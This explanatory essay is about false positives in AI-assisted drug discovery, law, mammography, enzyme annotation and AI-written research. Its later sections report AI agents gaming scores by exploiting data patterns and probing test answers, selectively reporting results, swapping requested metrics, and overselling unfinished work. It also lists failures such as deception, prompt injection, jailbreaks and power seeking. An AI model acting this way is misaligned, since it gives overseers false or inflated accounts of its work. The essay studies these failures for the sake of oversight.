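Chemists who look for new drugs dealt with high rates of false positives long before AI. They test large collections of molecules and expect nearly all of them to do nothing. They now use AI models to help choose which molecules to test, but they still rely on a laboratory test, called an *assay*, to determine which ones work.

Researchers looking for an antibiotic first train a model on molecules whose effect on a bacterium they have already measured. The model then scores every molecule in a much larger collection from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to stop the bacterium growing. Software removes molecules that look toxic, unstable or too similar to known antibiotics. The researchers buy or make some of the highest-scoring molecules that remain and add each one to a small well of bacteria. If the liquid stays clear, the bacteria haven't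 grown and the molecule is a *hit*. The researchers repeat the test on the hits and try each at a range of concentrations to plot a *dose-response curve* and find the lowest concentration that works. They then run *counter-assays* to check for other explanations of the result and for damage to human cells.

Most of the model's choices can fail and the search can still pay. Here is an example with invented but plausible costs.

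| Stage | Molecules | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ranks a collection | 10,000,000 | almost nothing | $2,000 |
| Researchers buy the best | 200 | $500 | $100,000 |
| First assay | 200 | $20 | $4,000 |
| Follow-up tests on the hits | 27 | $1,000 | $27,000 |

Suppose only 20 of the 200 molecules the model picked are active. If the first assay accepts 90% of the active molecules and 5% of the others, it gives 18 true hits and 9 false ones. If follow-up tests then remove the 9 false hits, the researchers have paid $133,000 for 18 active molecules, or about $7,400 each. If they had instead picked 200 molecules at random from a collection in which one in 200 is active, they would have paid about $128,000 per active molecule. The model therefore cuts the cost per active molecule by a factor of about 17, even though 90% of its picks are inactive.

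Obtaining the molecules accounts for most of the cost. If chemists had to make each one to order for $5,000, the cost per active molecule would rise to about $57,000. A user can therefore tolerate fewer false positives when candidates are expensive to make, even if the assay is cheap.

### Two searches for antibiotics

In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) first tested 2,560 approved drugs and natural products on *E. coli*, counting a molecule as a hit if it blocked at least 80% of growth. They then trained a model on the results and used it to search three other collections, adding new test results to its training data as they went.

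| Molecules tested | Tested | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection, no model | 2,560 | 120 | 4.7% |
| Highest-ranked from a library of 6,111 drugs and drug candidates | 99 | 51 | 52% |
| Lowest-ranked from the same library | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| Highest-ranked from a tuberculosis library of 9,997 molecules | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Chosen from 107 million molecules in a database | 23 | 8 | 35% |

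The best-known result was halicin, a molecule that other researchers had studied as a diabetes treatment. It stopped *E. coli* at a low concentration and treated two other bacterial infections in mice. The model had ranked it only 89th, but testing was cheap enough for the researchers to look that far down the list. They would have missed it if they could have paid for only 50 tests.

The failure on the tuberculosis library also did little harm. The highest score there was about 0.37, compared with 0.97 in the drug library, so the researchers had reason to expect poor results. They tested the 100 lowest-ranked molecules as well, found no hits, and used all 300 negative results to retrain the model before the largest search.

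The hit rates in the table are only roughly comparable. The original collection included approved drugs, some of them antibiotics, so a collection of arbitrary chemicals would probably have given fewer hits. The last row uses an easier standard, counting a molecule as a hit if it detectably slowed the growth of any of five species of bacteria. But the researchers had restricted that search to molecules unlike known antibiotics, which makes hits harder to find. The fairest comparison is between the 52% and the 3%, because those molecules came from the same library, although the lowest-ranked molecules are not a random sample of it.

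Newer models can also design molecules that no collection contains. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) generated 29 million molecules in a search for drugs against *Staphylococcus aureus*. Software filters reduced these to 4,831, and the researchers shortlisted 90 that looked varied and possible to make. They obtained 22 of these from a supplier, and six stopped the bacteria at 64 micrograms per millilitre or less, a hit rate of 27%.

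A parallel search for drugs against gonorrhoea started from a promising molecular fragment and generated about 7.5 million designs. Chemists tried to make 27 of the 80 shortlisted compounds. Synthesis failed for 25, and one of the two they made worked in the assay. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization*, a review of the field, warns that models without suitable constraints propose molecules that score well on a computer but are impractical or impossible to make.

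Krishnan and colleagues summarise their results as seven active compounds out of 24. That total excludes 16 other designs they made and tested against *S. aureus*, one of which worked weakly at the highest concentration tried. Including those designs gives eight out of 40, or 20%. When the researchers used their models to pick existing molecules unlike known antibiotics, 7 of 66 (11%) worked against gonorrhoea and 19 of 130 (15%) worked against *S. aureus*.

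The hits also varied in quality. The best of the six designs against *S. aureus*, called DN1, worked at 4 micrograms per millilitre and harmed human cells only at 32 times that concentration. The worst, DN4, needed 64 micrograms per millilitre and harmed human cells at twice that. Both count as hits in the 27%, but only DN1 looked like a possible medicine.

### When the assay is wrong

Some molecules produce a hit without doing what the chemists are looking for. Suppose an assay tests whether a molecule blocks an enzyme whose product glows, so a dark well counts as a hit. The well will also stay dark if the molecule absorbs the light without blocking the enzyme. Other molecules form clumps that many kinds of protein stick to, so they appear to block almost any enzyme.

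Repeating the assay exposes accidents such as a badly filled well, but a molecule that absorbs light will do so every time. A counter-assay changes a condition that the suspected error depends on. To test for absorbed light, chemists can add the molecule to the glowing product with no enzyme present. If the glow still fades, the original hit was false. To test for clumps, they can add a little detergent, which breaks the clumps apart, and see whether the effect disappears. They can also measure the same activity by a method that doesn't use light.

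Chemists have catalogued many structures, known as *pan-assay interference compounds*, or PAINS, that often cause false hits. Krishnan and colleagues used software to remove molecules with these structures before any testing. Such a filter probably throws away some good molecules, but this matters little when millions remain.

A hit can also be real but useless as a drug, because many substances that stop bacteria growing, such as bleach, are poisonous to all cells. A drug has to harm the bacteria at a dose that spares the patient, so Krishnan and colleagues tested their hits on three types of human cell.

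### The disputed materials of the A-Lab

Automated checks can also be wrong about what a robot has made. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to mix and bake powders and an AI system to interpret the results and propose the next experiments. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks, with a success rate of 71%, which implies about 58 attempts.

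The lab identifies its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software searches for the arrangement that best fits the pattern. More than one arrangement may fit. For example, if two metals scatter X-rays similarly, a crystal in which each metal has its own fixed positions can be hard to tell from one in which the two are mixed at random. An automatic analysis could then misidentify a known mixed compound as a new ordered one.

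The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the A-Lab's data. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) reports that the two chemists concluded that none of the compounds was new and that many of the claims came from errors in analysis or interpretation. If they are right, the check accepted dozens of false positives, and a leading journal published them as discoveries.

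The A-Lab team replied with a formal correction in *Nature*. Leonel da Silva and colleagues say it revised the paper's status and acknowledged its limitations. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the lab, still sees great value in its speed. He told Scientific American, in *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, that people who get rapid answers stay engaged and ask different questions. That is a good reason to run such a lab, but it doesn't answer the criticism, which was about identifying the products.

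Part of the difficulty was that showing a compound is new requires identifying it correctly and then establishing that nobody has reported it before. The lab's results are easier to trust when it measures the property its users want. In its battery work, for instance, it measures how well a material conducts ions, and a good conductor is useful whether or not it is new. Scientific American also describes an OpenAI agent that ran more than 36,000 different reactions in Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way to make protein. The agent cut the cost by 40% compared with a published benchmark. Thousands of those reactions could fail without casting doubt on the best recipe, as long as the laboratory measured that recipe's output correctly.

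### From a hit to a medicine

A hit shows only that a molecule stops bacteria in a dish. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) distinguishes *ligand discovery*, the search for molecules that bind to a target in the body, from drug discovery, where many more properties matter.

Krishnan and colleagues tested their two best compounds in mice. The gonorrhoea drug, NG1, reduced the number of bacteria about a thousandfold compared with untreated animals, and DN1 reduced a skin infection. When the results came out in August 2025, chemists were still modifying both compounds to prepare them for further testing, according to MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds*. Any resulting drug will still need safety studies and then trials in people, where most drugs fail. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed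 each stage between 2014 and 2023, which can be used to calculate how many of 1,000 drugs entering trials would pass each stage.

| Stage | Main question | Share that pass | Drugs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe enough, and at what dose? | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | Does a large trial confirm the benefit? | 55% | 72 |
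| Regulatory review | Do the benefits justify the risks? | 92% | 67 |

Some drugs that drop out are not false positives in the scientific sense. pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* points out that companies often abandon a drug because a competitor has left it with little chance of selling.

Failures at this point are expensive. In *AI for Bio*, Constantin puts the average research cost of an approved drug in the United States at $879 million, including failures, with nearly 90% spent on clinical trials. In the invented search above, a false positive that fails the first assay wastes $520. One that reaches a Phase III trial can waste many millions of dollars and several years, and patients may have taken a drug that did nothing for them. A false positive that is approved could harm far more people. Tolerance for AI errors can therefore be high at one stage and very low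 at another, even within the same field. Szalay makes a similar distinction in an essay for the OECD, noting that experiments can confirm AI predictions before patients are involved as long as AI is used only in research and development.

The chemist Derek Lowe, who writes the blog *In the Pipeline*, objects that AI companies are speeding up the wrong stage. In Chemistry World's *Robots queuing up to fail*, he argues that claims of an AI revolution in drug discovery overlook the biggest problem, failure in clinical trials. He often cites a 91% failure rate for drugs that enter human trials. Century of Bio's *Machine brains and their discontents* recounts that after disappointing trials at the AI drug company BenevolentAI, Lowe wrote that no existing AI system reduced clinical failures caused by toxicity or by choosing the wrong biological target.

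Laboratories have been able to screen huge collections of molecules for decades, yet clinical success rates have been flat for fifty years, according to Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with a leading analyst of drug research. The company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million laboratory experiments a week, but a mid-stage trial in 2024 of its drug for a neurovascular condition found it safe, with little evidence that it worked, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). More candidates could even make matters worse by congesting Phase II trials, which Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares to a slow toll booth with seven lanes of traffic feeding into it.

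The arithmetic also supports Lowe's view. Constantin's figures imply that if AI made everything before the trials free, companies would save little more than 10% per approved drug. By contrast, doubling the Phase II success rate to 56% would halve the number of Phase I and Phase II trials per approval, because companies would need to put only seven or eight drugs into Phase I for each one approved, compared with about 15 now.

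The best reply is that AI can help choose better drugs as well as find them faster. In *Evolving Drug Discovery*, Kazimi (2026), who runs the drug company Nimbus Therapeutics, accepts that discovery takes only about four of the ten or more years needed to develop a drug. He expects the larger benefit to come from dropping bad projects sooner and sending better molecules into trials. There is some evidence that companies can improve their choices. According to the newsletter Deep Phenotype, AstraZeneca raised its success rate from 4% to 19%, so the difficulty of biology alone does not determine a company's failure rate.

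A high failure rate also matters less if the failures come early. *You can have a "fail fast" mentality*, a post on the blog Infinite Regress, argues that companies cannot aim both to fail fast and to have a low failure rate. A company that stops ten hopeless drugs after small, cheap trials may do better than one that stops five after large ones. This is a fair criticism of the 91% figure taken alone, but not of Lowe's point about cost, because Phase II trials are already expensive and most drugs that enter them fail.

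So far, AI seems to have done more to make drugs safe than to make them effective. Dubach (2026) reports that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs pass Phase I, compared with 40–65% of drugs historically, but that only about 40% pass Phase II, the same rate he gives for other drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved none of them by February 2026. Better models of how proteins change shape might improve predictions of which drugs will work, a possibility Dubach calls "plausible but unproven" in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*.

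Lack of data makes that improvement difficult. A laboratory can measure thousands of molecules in a dish within days and train a model on the results. But researchers find out only late, and at great cost, whether a drug reaches the right human tissue or helps a patient once it gets there. According to Deep Phenotype, AI has made the least progress on problems without fast, cheap feedback. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* recommends gathering detailed data from small, early studies in people, so that models can learn from human results before companies commit to large trials.

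## Records from fields where the check is slow, missing or skipped

A chemist can test a doubtful molecule within days, and an inactive one harms nobody. False positives cause more trouble in other fields. Lawyers can look up a citation in about a minute, but some don't. Doctors can find out whether a suspicious mammogram is a false alarm only by giving the woman more tests. Very few biologists know enough about a particular enzyme to notice that a prediction about it is wrong. For research papers written by AI systems, there is no agreed standard for a sufficient check.

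### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and language models sometimes invent such decisions. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers filed a document in 2023 that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

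Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started his database of such cases in April 2025. It held 712 court decisions at the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

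The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But the decline may be smaller than it looks, because decisions can take months to reach the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 older cases, over 200 of which were added after the end of 2025. The recent counts will probably rise in the same way.

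Checking whether a case exists is quick and can be free. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, has a free tool that finds a case from its citation. It also offers developers a service that checks every citation in a document against a collection of more than 18 million. At a minute each, a lawyer could look up 30 citations by hand in half an hour. If the tool fails to find a genuine case, the lawyer loses a few more minutes looking elsewhere.

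The errors reached the courts because nobody checked the filings first. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* reports that one lawyer told a court he had not verified the quotations because he didn't know that AI often invents sources. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. She describes heavy caseloads, too little support, and legal research tools whose sellers claimed to have eliminated invented material. Small firms make up most of the profession, so the 90% figure isn't evidence that they are more careless.

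The penalty may also be too small to change anyone's habits. Suppose checking a document takes an hour worth $300, and an invented citation brings a fine of $2,500. A lawyer who considered only the money would check if the chance of a fine were above 12%. Lawyers also risk their reputation and their client's case, so checking is worthwhile even when the chance is much lower. But a lawyer who doesn't know that models invent cases will think the chance is close to zero.

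In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 fine. The judges listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one lawyer's brief. The lawyer never explained how she had verified the brief, and the court concluded that she hadn't. The brief attributed false quotations to real cases, so checking that the cited cases existed would not have exposed them. Finding them required opening each decision and searching for the quoted words, which takes only a few minutes.

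The judges ended up doing much of the checking that the lawyer had skipped, just as curl's maintainers had to test reports that the senders had not tested. The judges read summaries of the cited cases on several legal websites to test the lawyer's claim that the quotations came from there. The court had earlier considered requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that existing rules already made lawyers responsible for accuracy.

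Other mistakes take longer to find. Hicks points out that a lawyer has to read a case carefully to see whether it supports the argument. Finding out whether a later court has overturned it usually requires a paid service. Only a lawyer who knows the client can tell that a document concedes a point the client needed. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions or dropped good arguments. If better models stop inventing cases, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that a quick search won't find.

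### False alarms in breast screening

In breast screening, radiologists examine mammograms (breast X-rays), usually of women with no symptoms. If an image looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, which can settle whether she has cancer but also burden her. A screening programme therefore cannot tolerate false alarms as easily as a programmer who tests bug reports on a spare machine.

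The best evidence on AI in this setting comes from a Swedish trial by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

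Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer were not recalled. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same trial, so the groups can be compared per 1,000 women.

| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
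| Cancers found by screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms (approximate) | 15 | 15 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 1.55 | 1.76 |

About 30% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer, compared with 25% in the control group, so about 70% of the AI group's recalls were still false alarms. The system also found more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

A false alarm in breast screening can lead to more mammograms, an ultrasound scan and sometimes a needle biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for examination. In England about 65,000 women a year have such follow-up tests and turn out not to have cancer, according to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results*. Some still worry more about breast cancer up to three years later.

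A false alarm may also lead to a missed cancer later. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes an analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings in which 77% of women returned for another screening after a correct all-clear, compared with 67% after a false alarm with a recommended biopsy and 61% after one that required an early follow-up. Other data showed a drop of only about 3%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But in those data, women who did not return after a false alarm had about three times the odds of a cancer appearing between screenings.

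The Swedish result would have been much less attractive if AI had found the extra cancers simply by raising more alarms. If the false alarm rate had doubled to 3%, clinics would have recalled 15 more healthy women per 1,000 to find 1.4 more cancers, or about eleven for each extra cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how one weighs the harms, and countries disagree. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* notes that recall rates vary widely and that the Netherlands has traditionally kept its rate very low.

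Missed cancers take much longer to discover than false alarms, because doctors don't perform biopsies on women whose mammograms look normal. Gommers and colleagues had to count the cancers diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the true difference could plausibly range from 35% fewer to 18% more. This result was enough to show that AI had not made screening much worse, which was the trial's main question.

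A biopsy also cannot show whether a cancer would ever have harmed the woman. Finding and treating a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, so some of the extra cancers may be correct findings that did not benefit the women.

The trial tested radiologists and AI together, so it doesn't show how well radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. In smaller studies that Sánchez reviews, radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is right. In a trial using written case descriptions, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors must have rejected many correct answers or not prompted the model in a way that produced them.

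### Enzyme predictions that few people could judge

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and biologists don't know what many of them do. Thomas (2025), in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, describes a *Nature Communications* paper in which researchers trained a model on 22 million enzymes and used it to predict the functions of about 450 from the bacterium *E. coli*. The model did well on test data held back from training. The researchers picked three of the *E. coli* predictions at random, tested them in the laboratory and reported that all three were right.

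One of the three concerned an enzyme called YciO. The model predicted that it does the same job as a related protein, TsaC. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied both more than a decade earlier and knew the prediction was wrong. *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC even when it makes extra YciO, so YciO cannot do TsaC's job. The laboratory test had detected some of the predicted activity, but it was over 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's.

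De Crécy-Lagard and her colleagues then examined the other predictions and found that 135 were not new, because UniProt, the public database that supplied the training data, already listed them. Another 148 repeated the same very specific functions, up to 12 times each, which is biologically implausible. Some predictions also contradicted what is known about the bacterium. For instance, the model predicted that one enzyme makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* doesn't produce.

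Together, the 135 and the 148 make up 63% of the predictions. That is not quite an error rate, because a prediction that UniProt already lists may be correct even though it is not a discovery. Even if all three laboratory tests had been sound, they could not have ruled out an error rate that high, because three successes out of three are compatible with an error rate of up to 63% at the usual 95% confidence level.

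The good score on the held-back data was also weak evidence for the claim that mattered, because those enzymes had known functions. The score measured how well the model extended existing labels to similar enzymes. De Crécy-Lagard and her colleagues argue that a model trained this way cannot, by design, discover a function missing from its training data. Thomas adds that some test data may have leaked into the training data, which would have raised the score.

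Anyone could have found the 135 old results by searching UniProt, and a general microbiologist might have questioned the mycothiol prediction. But the error that started the investigation was found only because someone who had worked on that enzyme happened to read the paper. A journal might need dozens of such people to check all 450 predictions properly.

They would also have little reason to take part. The original paper had about 22,000 views and ranked in the top 5% of research for online attention, while Thomas (2026), in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences*, expected the correction to receive only a small fraction of its views and citations. Thomas recounts that De Crécy-Lagard contacted the researchers and the journal, and then went through several rejections. Meanwhile, wrong functions enter databases such as UniProt, where they can become training data for the next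 model.

### Research papers written by AI systems

Some AI systems carry out a whole research project, from hypothesis to finished paper. Papers produced this way, with varying amounts of human help, passed peer review at several AI venues in 2025. Peer reviewers usually see only the paper, and some flaws can't be detected from the paper alone.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four such flaws. It uses an invented task that the underlying models could not have seen in training. A program receives a row of coloured shapes and has to learn a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

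They tested each flaw separately:

- **Choosing easy benchmarks.** The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets with meaningless names, seeing only the best previous score on each. They tended to choose datasets with high previous scores or the first ones on the list.
- **Using the test data in training.** The researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest program could not be expected to score above 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked, but both sometimes made their own datasets or used only part of the data provided without saying so in the paper.
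- **Misusing measures of success.** The systems did not deliberately choose flattering measures. However, their choices could depend on the order in which the instructions listed the measures, and they sometimes replaced the one that the user had asked for.
- **Selecting results afterwards.** Both systems looked at test scores when deciding which experiments to report, and favoured those with high scores even if the training or validation results were weak.

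Choosing which results to report after seeing them can make a method look better than it is, even when every number in the paper is accurate. Suppose a system tries 20 versions of a program, each of which is right 70% of the time. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck will move their scores by a percentage point or two. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 73% on average. A paper that reports only this version will show a three-point improvement that doesn't exist, and a reader who recalculates the score will also get 73%.

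The project's records would show the other 19 versions. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether a project had one of the flaws. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is no better than chance if half the projects are flawed. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Its F1 score, which is high only if the model catches most of the flaws and raises few false alarms, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research.

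That would help a great deal, but an auditor with 74% accuracy would still make many errors. If half of the submitted projects were flawed and the auditor were equally accurate on good and bad ones, about a quarter of the projects it passed would have a flaw. The auditor also knew which four flaws to look for. Human reviewers or newer models might do better, and newer research systems might make different mistakes.

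Journals appear to miss much simpler errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them. Most of the papers were not the work of AI scientist systems, but if publishers often fail to notice that a reference is invented, they are unlikely to notice that a system ran 20 experiments and reported only one.

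Outside structured experiments, the main evidence that an AI system succeeded may be its own report. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, observed in 2026 that models oversell unfinished work on tasks that are hard to check. A user who receives a confident summary has to redo part of the work to find out what is missing.

One reply is that many tasks are hard to check only at first. After six months, it may be clear whether the predictions in a strategy memo came true, and developers could use such delayed results to train and test their models. They could also train models to flag uncertain answers. This approach works for forecasts and for software that people go on to use, but it helps much less with questions such as whether a research programme rests on a sound idea, because experts may still disagree years later.

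### Why the errors survived

The four cases need different remedies because different things went wrong.

| Field | Best available check | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Court filings | Looking up and reading the cited case | Some lawyers don't do it |
| Breast screening | More imaging and a biopsy | The check burdens healthy women |
| Enzyme functions | Database searches and specialist review | A good test score replaced the check, and few people can or want to do it |
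| AI-written papers | An audit of the logs and code | The audit is unreliable, and there is no agreed standard to audit against |

Courts could solve much of their problem with existing technology by running an automatic citation search on every document as it arrives, and journals could do the same with references. The person with the least reason to check would then no longer decide whether a check happens. In breast screening, more checking would add to the harm, so the useful improvement is a model that raises fewer false alarms. A better model would also help biologists, but a higher score on the same kind of test data would not show that they had one.

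These records differ in how far they support general claims. The Swedish trial randomly assigned women to two groups and followed all of them, so it gives error rates for that screening programme. Charlotin's database includes only cases in which a court noticed invented citations and wrote about them. His count would rise if judges got better at spotting them, even if lawyers filed no more of them. Nobody knows how many documents lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly, so the 2,334 cases cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material.

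The enzyme paper is a single case, and Thomas chose it because it was striking. It shows that hundreds of doubtful predictions can pass peer review at a respected journal, but not how often this happens. She asks how many other impressive papers would fail the same scrutiny. Collecting more exposed cases can't answer that, because it would still leave out the errors nobody noticed. A journal could estimate the rate by sending its reviewers papers with known flaws and counting how many they accept.

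## Trials of AI agents on alignment research

Alignment research ranges from experiments, such as training a model to stop deceiving its users, to conceptual questions, such as how people could tell whether a system more capable than them is honest.

In 2026, Anthropic published two trials in which AI agents worked on alignment problems largely on their own. There is no agreed way to check AI-written papers, but both trials avoided this problem by using *outcome-gradable* tasks, which are graded by a score on data the researcher cannot see. An agent could propose many bad ideas without doing harm, as long as the score showed that they were bad.

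### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called *weak-to-strong supervision*, by training a strong model on examples that a weaker model has labeled, sometimes wrongly. Ideally, the strong model draws on its existing capabilities and ends up outperforming the weaker one.

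The usual measure of success is *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* gives the formula:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's score, "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the score the strong model would reach with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that copies all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

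In the April trial, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. With the invented scores above, the student would be right 64.6% of the time at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4% of the time at 0.97.

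The agents proposed their own ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments, and shared findings and code with one another. Each sent its model's predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

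The comparison with the two researchers gave the agents an advantage. The researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for 800 hours in total. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours. The result is better evidence that agents can search cheaply and for a long time than that they do better research per hour.

### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

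Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the agents' methods that worked on one set of chat replies also worked on mathematics and code, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

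The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The technical report identifies the method as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, not the one that reached 0.97. It estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects the labels using the strong model's own judgement. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported the result as the winning method failing in production, and Anthropic's own summary also calls the tested method the agents' most effective. Nobody has reported a production test of the method that reached 0.97.

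Wen and colleagues suspect that their method of eliciting Sonnet 4's judgement was too crude, since they tried only one way of asking it to choose between two replies. They may be right, but they also acknowledge the more general problem that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

### Raising the score without solving the problem

Some agents found ways to score well without making progress on weak-to-strong supervision. On the mathematics and code tasks, they used patterns in the data that revealed many of the answers, or worked out answers without using the teacher or the student. Others used the scores to learn about the test answers. Models in training exploit faulty checkers in a similar way, but these agents did so while working on the task, without further training.

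The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to game, and none of them predicted what the agents would do. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

Testing on unfamiliar questions did not always expose the problem. In mathematics and code, methods that relied on patterns in the data also did well on the researchers' separate test questions, which were harder or came from different competitions, evidently because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents several datasets and then testing their ideas on new ones.

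### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

The August trial, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered a wider range of problems. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small model. The paper's first version had a less cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

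An agent first read other agents' survey of earlier research. It then proposed a method, described it in a short paper and submitted the code to an AI monitor for approval. The approved program trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate system scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks were used but never saw the test questions.

The score was the share of the safety gap that a method closed. If a model behaves well in 60% of test cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to perfect behaviour. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. A method that closes 81% of the gap on one benchmark and 25% on the other scores 45% overall, and a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall.

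| Failure | What the model does wrong | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
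| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new situations and tries to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.

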